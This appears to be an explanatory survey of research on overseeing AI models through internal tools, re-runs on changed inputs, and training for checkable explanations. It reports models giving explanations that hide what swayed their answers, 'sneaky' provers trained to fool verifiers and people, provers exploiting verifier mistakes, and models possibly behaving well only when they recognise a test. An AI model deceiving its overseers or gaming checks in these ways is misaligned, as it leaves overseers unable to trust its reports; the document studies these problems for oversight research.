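The Center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a good enough explanation always makes it possible to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. If the outputs have variance *V*, the average of *N* random runs has an expected squared error of *V*/*N*. The conjecture is that every network has an explanation, at most roughly as long as its list of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the average output with an expected squared error of at most *V*/*N* in about the time of *N* runs. An explanation could meet this standard just by containing the average, so the algorithm has to answer a random selection of related questions about the network.

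The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic". The Center has no formal definition, but roughly it means never assuming that unexamined inputs resemble the examined ones. Suppose the loan model refuses 100 random applications. A sampling estimate would put its refusal rate close to 100 percent. A mechanistic estimate would include those 100 refusals but derive the rest from the network's structure. The aim is to avoid being fooled by a model that behaves well only on the inputs someone happens to test.

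People don't need to be able to read such an explanation, because only an algorithm has to use it. The Center expects that it may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. The overseer would receive an estimate, such as the probability of a catastrophe, without learning why the model behaves as it does.

The Center doesn't require the algorithm to be able to check the explanation. Requiring a check could multiply the running time by the size of the network, which the Center doesn't expect to be feasible. The main form of the conjecture is only that a good explanation exists, and it doesn't cover how to find one. In a variant that does, a second program monitors the network's training and builds the explanation alongside it. The guarantee of accuracy would then apply to the whole process, on average over the randomness of training. An overseer could therefore rely on the explanation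 only if she trusted the process that produced it, and she would have no such assurance if a developer handed her a finished model with an explanation attached.

One reason to watch the training is theoretical. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) notes that, according to most cryptographers, any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless.

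The Center has results for much simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) consider networks with random weights and inputs that follow a bell curve. Their method starts from a statistical description of the inputs, including their averages and correlations, and calculates how each layer changes that description, without running any inputs through the network.

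For a network with *n* neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling needs on the order of *n*²/*ε*² operations to reach a typical error of *ε*. Wu and colleagues prove that their method needs only on the order of *n*/*ε*² if *ε* is small enough, so its advantage grows with the network's width. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of their method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

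The method did especially well on rare events. The team estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold and compared the results with those from 5,695 sampled runs, which took a similar amount of computation. For events rarer than one in 5,695, a sample of that size is less accurate than guessing zero. The method's typical error stayed below 30 percent even for events about 100 times rarer, or roughly one in 570,000.

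This result shows that an algorithm can beat sampling by reasoning about a network's weights, but only for untrained networks. The guarantees are averages over random weights, and training creates structure in the weights. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the standard method. They expect that an accurate estimate for a trained network will require information about its training. The 2026 overview acknowledges that the Center doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding the structure in a trained network and using it in an estimate. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe would also require a precise definition of catastrophe and a description of the inputs the model will receive in use.

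### Do internal tools help to predict a model?

Other interpretability tools don't provide guarantees, but they already work on language models. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an overseer can learn more from these tools than from a model's answers and its own explanations, using 720 small language models trained to follow known rules.

Each model makes yes-or-no decisions, for example about whether to buy a car, based on ten fields. Its rule is a randomly chosen decision tree that uses one to four of those fields. The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their decisions correctly, a third to explain them with a false rule based on entirely different fields, and a third only to make decisions.

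For each model, one AI system received ten random inputs with the model's answers and had to work out the rule behind them. A second system then used this rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. In some versions of the test, the first system also received the model's explanations or the output of one interpretability tool. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions.

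| Added to the ten answers | No explanation trained | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

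Asking the models to explain themselves worked at least as well as any internal tool when their explanations were true, but slightly worse than using the ten answers alone when they were false. The predicting system had no warning of the false explanations, and when given them it was more likely than chance to include the irrelevant fields in its rule.

Only the gradient-based methods helped when true explanations were unavailable, adding roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. A gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a slight change in each part of the input, and relevance patching refines this idea. The other three tools made no reliable difference: the logit lens, which translates the network's intermediate states into words; sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into features; and circuit tracing, which maps how such features influence one another.

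Zhong and colleagues investigated why the tools differed so much. For a set of car-buying models, they calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether a field was part of the model's rule. The share was more than half for relevance patching and about 2 percent for the logit lens. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended on which field was being scored. The logit lens therefore mostly detected that the input mentioned, for example, a car's colour, and gave little information about whether the colour affected the decision.

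The team also proves a limit on how much any internal tool can improve predictions of the model's next answer. Let *I* be the information that the tool provides about that answer beyond what the known answers and the explanation provide. The tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(*I*/2). If a true explanation already determines that answer, *I* is zero and the tool can't improve the prediction.

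Internal tools helped most when few answers were known. With only three, relevance patching added about 10 points if the explanations were false or missing, and this advantage shrank as the number of known answers grew. Rules with four fields remained difficult for every method, with accuracies between 57 and 61 percent, when guessing would give about 50. The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours searching for better methods. It tried 78 variants and improved on relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points.

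The comparison is somewhat unfair to re-runs, because the ten inputs were random. An overseer who could choose her own inputs might start from one application and change each of the ten fields in turn, which would reveal every field that can change that decision on its own. A single gradient gives similar information about small changes to each field, and takes as much computation as a few runs. Pando therefore doesn't show that looking inside a model is better than well-chosen re-runs. Zhong and colleagues list the fixed choice of inputs among the study's limitations, along with the small models and artificial rules. They argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in real audits. This is reasonable for rules that depend on a few clearly labelled fields, but a tool that is poor at finding such rules might still detect other things well, such as a hidden topic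 or goal.

### What would falsify a claim about the inside

A tool can also produce an impressive figure for reasons unrelated to the claim it seems to support. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for one such claim, that a model's explanation draws on whatever caused its answer.

In the experiment, language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, the models mentioned the expert only 0.4 to 6.4 percent of the time. The text alone can't show whether a model uses the expert's opinion while it writes the explanation, because it might do so without mentioning the expert.

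Researchers usually offer three kinds of evidence that a network uses a piece of information. They show that a few components account for most of the information's effect, that copying internal activity from one run into another changes the output, or that they can read the information from the network's activity. Eftekharizadeh argues that each result needs to be compared with a control that goes through the same procedure without that information, and that only the difference counts as evidence.

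In the copying test, Eftekharizadeh copied activity from the run in which a model answered into the run in which it explained the answer. This shifted the model's output by 0.194 on the study's scale, but copying activity from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activity from another run, whatever the expert had said, so the shift is weak evidence that the expert's opinion carries over into the explanation.

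In another test, Eftekharizadeh looked for a pattern in the network's activity that revealed which option the expert had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, the method's reconstruction of the relevant differences in activity explained 95 percent of the variation. Erasing the pattern had a small but clear effect on the explanation, larger than that of erasing a random pattern with similar statistical properties. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels that showed which option the expert had named and fitted a new pattern to them, erasing this meaningless pattern produced 61 to 76 percent of the same effect, above the 50 percent limit set before looking at the test data.

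None of the three main models met the standard. A fourth met it on one measure, but the change to its activity was about 3 to 12 times as large as the changes in the controls, which could explain the difference. A failed test leaves the claim unestablished but doesn't prove that the explanation ignores the real cause, because the model could use the information in a way that the test doesn't detect. Passing the test isn't enough to establish the claim, since the control may differ from the real test in some other way, as it did for the fourth model.

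The study covers one kind of misleading sentence and four small models, so it is weak evidence about how often larger models' explanations draw on the real causes of their answers. Its controls are more widely useful. An overseer who receives a claim about a model's internal workings can ask what result the same method gives when the labels are scrambled, and whether the researchers chose their limits before seeing the data. She doesn't need to understand the network to ask this, but she does need either the researchers' records or enough access to the model to repeat the test.

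## Experiments that re-run the model on changed inputs

Most overseers can't inspect the network's internals, but they can submit a changed input and see what the model does. Several research groups have used such re-runs to measure how often models explain themselves correctly. Counterfactual edits are the simplest case because a single run shows whether an edit is valid.

### Edits that models write about themselves

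Suppose a language model tells a doctor that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. The doctor asks what would change this prediction, and the model replies that it would have predicted low risk at 110. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such changes are valid and minimal.

Showing that an edit is minimal normally takes a long search, so the researchers chose three tasks small enough that they could run each model on every possible input. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 from their age and education, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and whether a patient has heart disease from four facts about them. Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs. With a model's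 answers to all of them, the researchers could look up the smallest edit that would flip any given answer. They measured an edit's size by taking the change in each field as a fraction of that field's range and averaging across the fields, so changing every field from one extreme to the other has size 1.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When asked only for an edit that would change the answer, the models usually gave a valid one, but it was much larger than necessary. All of o3's edits were valid, but they exceeded the smallest possible edit by an average of 0.16 on the income task, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When o3 had to get a prediction above $1.5 million, 46 percent of the time it proposed the largest house in the table, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four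 floors. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9 percent of the edits were the smallest possible.

The researchers then asked the models for the smallest edit that would change the answer and told them the measure of edit size. Average validity on the income task fell from 97 to 36 percent. The edits that still worked were close to minimal, but most of those that failed were too small. The average share of exactly minimal edits rose to 14.9 percent, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any task.

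A model can therefore pass the one-run validity check with an edit that is almost useless. Any competent model would classify the largest house in the table as expensive, so o3's edit doesn't show whether floor area or the number of bathrooms decided the original answer. In the loan example, the model could always give €100,000 a month as an income at which it would have approved the loan. The overseer could confirm this in one run and learn almost nothing about why the model refused the loan at €2,400.

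She can still use an oversized edit as the starting point for her own search. If only the income changes, she can test the midpoint between €2,400 and €100,000, then the midpoint of the half in which the answer flips, and so on. After 17 runs, she has an income at which the model approves the application but would refuse it at one euro less. If a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, this is the smallest income that would have been enough. But by then she has done most of the explaining herself. The method also doesn't generally find the smallest edit when several fields change at once.

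Mayne and colleagues also looked for the cause of the failures and found that unstable answers could explain only a few. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid edits remained invalid under every wording. Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle for the reasoning models either, since they picked the closest of four inputs at least 98 percent of the time.

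The models did not seem to predict their own answers by default. The team read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces for the house-price task. The model compared distances correctly, but the traces treated the decision as some other model's, and none addressed whether its own answer would change. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its validity only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

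### Why larger models can look better

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) gives a more favourable picture of larger models. Ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families judged whether film reviews were positive and how pairs of sentences were logically related. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to flip its own answer, and the researchers ran it again on the edited text.

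The flip rate, the share of valid edits, rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The models ranged from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, or about six doublings. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the answer.

Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and the quality of its edits. Their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, so they did not test the small models that make up much of the range in the newer study. The tasks also require different knowledge. A model can flip the classification of a film review by replacing "terrible" with "great", which requires knowledge of what makes a review positive, whereas finding the smallest change to a house that would change the model's answer requires knowledge of the model's own threshold.

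Kalyvas and colleagues also measured minimality differently, by how much of the original text survived, since nobody can search every possible text for the smallest edit. An edit that changes eight words of a long review therefore looks nearly minimal even if changing one word would have sufficed. Their results show that larger models are better at flipping their own answers with fairly small edits, but not that these models can locate their own decision boundaries.

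The conflict between making small edits and making valid ones also appeared in the newer study. In one version, the models first named the words that mattered most and then changed those. These edits were closer to the original text and agreed better with the human annotations, but they were no more reliable at flipping the answer, and often less. An overseer who judged the edits by reading them would probably have preferred this version, and would have had to re-run the model to discover the problem.

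### Predicting the model from its explanation

Most explanations don't specify a changed input to test. A model that refuses a loan may write a paragraph about debts, income and job security, and no single run can confirm or refute the whole paragraph. Researchers can test such an explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict the model's answers on other inputs, a property called simulatability.

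*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the reader uses an explanation to predict the model's answer to the original input. In counterfactual simulation, the reader already knows that answer and predicts the model's answer to a changed input. Forward simulation can be too easy, because the explanation may reveal the answer.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply counterfactual simulation to free-text explanations. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in Morocco rarely eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would therefore expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to get there too. But when the researchers asked, it said that pork belly is not hard to find, so its explanation, though reasonable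 about Morocco, was misleading about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

The paper introduced two measures, simulation precision and simulation generality. Simulation precision is the share of changed inputs on which the model answers as its explanation implies, counting only inputs for which the explanation implies an answer. Simulation generality is one minus the average similarity between those inputs, so it is higher when they are more varied. The two measures resemble the precision and coverage of a decision rule. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, its explanation is fairly general because it also implies answers about sparrows and penguins. The explanation loses precision if the model then says that penguins can't fly.

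On yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 to 84 percent, compared with about 77 percent for GPT-3.5. People's ratings of how convincing the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (0.01), although the raters agreed moderately with one another (0.39). A developer who trains a model to write explanations that people like therefore can't assume that those explanations will also make the model easier to predict.

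A precision of around 80 percent is hard to interpret, however, because readers might have predicted many of the same answers without an explanation.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

In their 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues compare predictions made with and without the explanation. Their measure, the normalized simulatability gain, is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

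If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the predictor makes 30 percent fewer errors. A gain of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

The researchers collected 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, employees who might leave their jobs, and unavoidable car crashes. In six of the datasets, each pair consisted of two existing records that differed in at most two fields. Eighteen models answered the first question in each pair and explained their answers. Five models or model versions, some of them among the eighteen, then predicted each model's answer to the second question, once with its explanation and once with only its original answer. The researchers checked these predictions by running the explaining model on the second question.

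The explanations helped on average for all 18 models, with gains of 11 to 37 percent. The table shows six of these models. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the share of cases where all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Explaining model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
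| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. The gain also varied widely by subject, averaging 43 percent for questions about diabetes and 6 percent for the car-crash dilemmas, where one Gemma model's explanations had a gain of −30 percent. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model's explanations will be helpful on one subject because they are helpful on another.

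Part of the gain came from reducing the predictors' tendency to expect changes that did not happen. Without explanations, they predicted a change in 17 to 39 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, they did so in 12 to 20 percent. The two strongest predictors started with higher accuracy and gained about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 to 12 for the other three. They also eliminated a smaller share of their avoidable errors, 23 to 24 percent compared with 33 to 36 percent. An overseer who can already predict the model fairly well may therefore benefit less than the averages suggest.

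### Does a model know something about itself?

A convincing argument for an answer might help predictors even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave her company. In their explanations, GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently she had joined, while Claude emphasised her low salary for someone of her age and education. The researchers then changed the record so that she had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 switched to predicting that she would stay, but Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer when they had that model's explanation,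 and got it wrong when they had the other model's.

On average, the difference was much smaller. A model's own explanations produced gains only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations borrowed from other models. Across the five model families, borrowed explanations provided 88 to 95 percent of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from good reasons for the answer, which another model could supply. The remaining benefit is evidence of some self-knowledge. A model's access to its own reasoning trace may explain part of that remainder, but the Gemma models, which don't write such traces, also had a small advantage.

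### Explanations that mislead every predictor

The 5 to 15 percent figure for explanations that misled all five predictors may overstate the harm, because it includes cases the predictors would have gotten wrong without the explanation. But some explanations clearly supported the wrong prediction. In the dilemma where GPT-5.2 contradicted its own principle after the researchers swapped the sexes, Claude Opus 4.5 cited a similar principle and contradicted it too.

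Other explanations misled by omission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman who worked as an executive earned more than $50,000, citing mainly her occupation. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, education and working hours. The first explanation discussed the effects of sex and education at length but did not mention race or marital status. Because race and marital status both changed, this pair doesn't show which one mattered. An overseer could find out with two more runs, changing one at a time, unless the answer flips only when both change.

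This was not a general pattern. In the income data, explanations were no more likely to mislead the predictors when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same. The risk rose most for some fields with an obvious bearing on the question. In the breast cancer data, for example, it was 1.8 times as high when the changed record differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the misleading explanations mostly reflected difficulty in describing complicated judgments, rather than attempts to hide social bias. This is plausible for the datasets as a whole, but a rejected applicant could still get an explanation that leaves out the factor that decided her case.

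Some wrong predictions were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers ran two models repeatedly to measure how well a predictor would do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. The gain would have been 78 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The models' explanations achieved a gain of about 35 percent, so variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall.

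### Which changes to test

These results depend heavily on which changed inputs are used. In a test with Qwen 3 32B, the gain shrank as the researchers allowed more fields to differ. A question very different from the original can also test something other than the explanation. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether it would say that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the reader has to know what the model believes about dollar bills.

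Artificial changes can produce impossible inputs. When Mayne and colleagues tried an existing method that changes one concept at a time, it produced a record of a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. A model's answer about her is weak evidence of how it treats real patients. Pairing existing records makes this problem less likely, but it can't test combinations that are missing from the data. An overseer who wants to know about a rare group of applicants may have to write the changed applications herself.

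*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared seven ways of changing yes-or-no questions. In three, language models wrote new questions freely. The other four made specific changes, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?", replacing a key word with a related one, or adding a relevant fact. Two AI judges then predicted the explaining model's answers with and without its explanations.

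The explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15. Questions that replaced a key word often produced the largest gains for the weaker judge, whereas questions that changed "all" to "some" were among the best for the stronger one. When the question contained an added fact, the stronger judge had less to gain because it was already right 63 percent of the time without an explanation, compared with 41 percent for the weaker judge.

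An accuracy of 41 percent is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, probably because the judges could decline to predict. Some of the improvement may have come from judges declining less often. Hong and Roth also warn that judges tend to repeat the model's original answer. Their accuracy would therefore look too high on a test where most answers stay the same and too low on one where most answers flip.

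In these studies, longer reasoning didn't necessarily help the reader. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between reasoning a model wrote before its answer and explanations it wrote afterwards, and Hong and Roth found slightly larger gains for explanations written afterwards. With the Qwen 3 models, the explanations addressed to users averaged 135 words and were more useful to predictors than the raw reasoning traces, which averaged 722. An overseer with little time can therefore start with the short explanation.

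*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) reports that measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially, which is a reason to be more cautious about relying on a single score.

### Answers longer than a yes or no

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations let readers predict what a model's summary or medical advice will contain, since nobody can predict the exact wording.

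They divided each explanation into small units of information. If a model explains that its news summary covers the key event and includes a quotation, a reader would expect both in its summary of another article that contains them. Precision is the share of these expected units that appear in the new summary. For medical advice, the units in the explanation are the patient's details and the recommendations. If another patient has the same relevant details, such as frequent sneezing and a runny nose for more than three months, the reader would expect the same recommendations.

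GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 81 to 89 percent for news summaries but only 51 to 59 percent for medical advice. The medical explanations also applied to a narrower range of cases. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the method suits tasks that depend on a general skill, like summarising, better than tasks that depend on detailed knowledge.

Any good summary mentions the key event, so the high score for summaries is less impressive than it looks. The researchers didn't measure how well readers could predict the contents without an explanation, so the scores don't show how much the explanations added.

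The medical test was also harder to carry out. GPT-4 Turbo correctly divided 96 percent of the summary explanations into units, but only 57 percent of the medical ones. Of the 90 changed medical questions, 52 contained all the details needed for a prediction, compared with 74 of the 76 changed articles. As a check, the team gave the model the original explanation when it wrote its new answers, and precision rose to 100 percent. This suggests that the medical scores were low mostly because the model gave advice that its explanation did not lead readers to expect.

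### Surprising behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. When an AI model found a case, it edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to investigate the cause. For the evaluation data, the researchers sampled 30 responses to each version to measure how often the behaviour occurred.

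In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a program with a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers, max and min, and adds min to a random whole number from 0 to max − 1. When max is 10 and min is 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9.

Changing the names max and min to a and b reduced the errors to 1 in 30, but with the names upper and lower, Gemma was still wrong 57 percent of the time. It made the mistake in 93 percent of responses when it was given the function without the rest of the program, so the surrounding code was not the cause. When a comment described what the two numbers actually do, it was still wrong 73 percent of the time. These runs strongly support the explanation that the names misled the model.

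Sampling 30 responses for each of 5 to 15 edits takes 150 to 450 runs. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2 with a strong AI investigator and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. Once someone has found the cause, an overseer can test the main claim by renaming two words and sampling a few dozen responses.

A good explanation can also save her the most work here, by helping her choose which change to try. Once she has a changed input in mind, she doesn't need an explanation to predict the model's answer, because she can run the model.

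Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models to explain their behaviour, then gave the explanations to five predictors of different strengths. The predictors had to judge whether particular edits would greatly change how often the behaviour occurred. On average, the predictors did no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone. After the researchers trained the Qwen models on the results of earlier investigations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently proposed specific edits that often did not have a large effect.

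The contrast with the gains of 11 to 37 percent probably has several causes. Mayne and colleagues used routine questions, while Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was surprising. Predictors in the newer study could read the model's whole response even without an explanation, so the explanation had less to add. The edits that made no difference were also hard to rule out, because the investigator had considered them promising enough to test. The more favourable results are probably the better guide for routine decisions like the refused loan, but an overseer investigating a strange mistake should expect less from the model's own account.

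The evidence on self-knowledge is also mixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model learned to predict the other about as well as the other predicted itself. The researchers suspect that any advantage from self-knowledge is fragile or appears only with more training data.

Giving a strong predictor three tools that describe a network's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its accuracy either. The tools usually detected both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two. One tool, which describes the activity in ordinary language, stated a causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

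### The process behind the answers

A model can behave exactly as its explanation predicts and still reach its answers in another way, as Claude did when it claimed to carry the 1. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat explanations as claims about the model's behaviour, not its internal computation. The experiment with borrowed explanations supports this approach, because if another model's explanations predict Claude's answers nearly as well as Claude's own do, successful predictions are weak evidence that Claude has described its internal computation.

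An accurate explanation can also fail a test that uses only one re-run. In a dilemma with five deaths on either side, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked one option arbitrarily because it had to choose. If this was true, it could pick the other option on the next run. To test the claim, an overseer would have to run the dilemma many times and check whether the model picks each option about equally often, both before and after swapping the victims' descriptions.

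The average gains also come from settings where the models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for models that try to conceal their reasoning, and they warn that an average may not give enough assurance where a single failure could be serious. Developers could try to raise these scores by rewarding models for reasoning that helps others predict their behavior.

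Some suspected causes are hard to test by changing the input. For example, an overseer may suspect that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, even though it never mentioned this. She can make the prompt look more realistic, but that also changes the text in other ways that might affect the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite this as a case where no clean experiment on the prompt exists. Developers already investigate such suspicions with tools that read the network's internal activity, but they have no independent way to check the tools' output.

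## Training models to give explanations that pass a check

A developer who can score explanations automatically can also train a model to get higher scores. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. If the score comes from a check, the model may learn to give explanations that are true and easy to test. But it may also learn other ways to pass, such as making vague statements or writing in a style that the checker trusts.

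### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported an influential early experiment on claims about the answer. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded only correct final answers, accuracy rose, but the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. Hired checkers, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

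The team then tried a prover-verifier game. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it. Each round starts by training a new verifier on solutions from earlier provers, including those that fooled the previous verifier, using the known answers to the problems. The prover then trains against this new verifier.

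Kirchner and colleagues aim for checkability, which they define as completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and soundness means that no prover from the same family of models can get a wrong solution accepted. Real networks can only approximate these properties, and the researchers could test soundness only against the attacks they tried.

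Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. In one late example, the only flaw was an equation that misstated a sentence in the problem. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training had used no human judgments. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training against a small model may therefore also produce a model better at deceiving people.

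The method worked with verifiers trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, training became unstable. With one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't do the checking at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. But they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

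The known answers were essential. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct, it often learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes, and its accuracy fell below 20 percent. Repeating this process generally made the verifier harder to fool, but another flawed pilot study found no significant improvement in people's judgments.

By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover was much more accurate than that model. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax.

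### A separate translator

A single prover has to both find the answer and write a solution that the verifier can follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggested giving the second task to another model. Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They put the legibility tax in the earlier experiment at about 20 percentage points, with 60 percent of answers correct instead of 80.

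A solver is first trained only for correct answers and then left unchanged. A second model, the translator, receives the solver's work and rewrites it for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, but not necessarily the reasoning behind it. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
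|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from an ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator avoided the tax almost completely, giving the same answer as the solver 99.8 percent of the time. This is not very surprising, because the translator could read the solver's answer and was penalized for changing it. Its solutions became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check. They also acknowledge that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its low score. The experiment used a small model from 2023 as the solver and translator.

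A translator that keeps the solver's answer has to justify it even when it is wrong, and the solver was wrong on 43 percent of the problems. In those cases, the overseer depends on the verifier to catch the error. The translated solution also doesn't show how the solver reached its answer.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

Maths problems come with answers that a developer can use for training, but no such answers exist for why a model refused a loan. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the right explanation depends on the model's own decisions and how they change when the input changes. A developer therefore can't prepare one set of correct explanations and reuse it for every model, or even throughout the training of one model.

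Re-runs can provide the missing information. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model when its reasoning about one question helps a second model, the simulator, predict its answer to another. The method has five steps:

1. Create a pair of inputs. In the simpler version, the first is a question with an inserted cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the second is the same question without the cue.
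2. Run the model on both inputs, and keep its reasoning on the first.
3. Give the simulator the first input with the model's reasoning and answer, and ask it to predict the answer to the second. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. Ask the model to rewrite any misleading reasoning so that it states the cue's influence. Try up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
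5. Train the model on the good and bad examples, then repeat from the second step.

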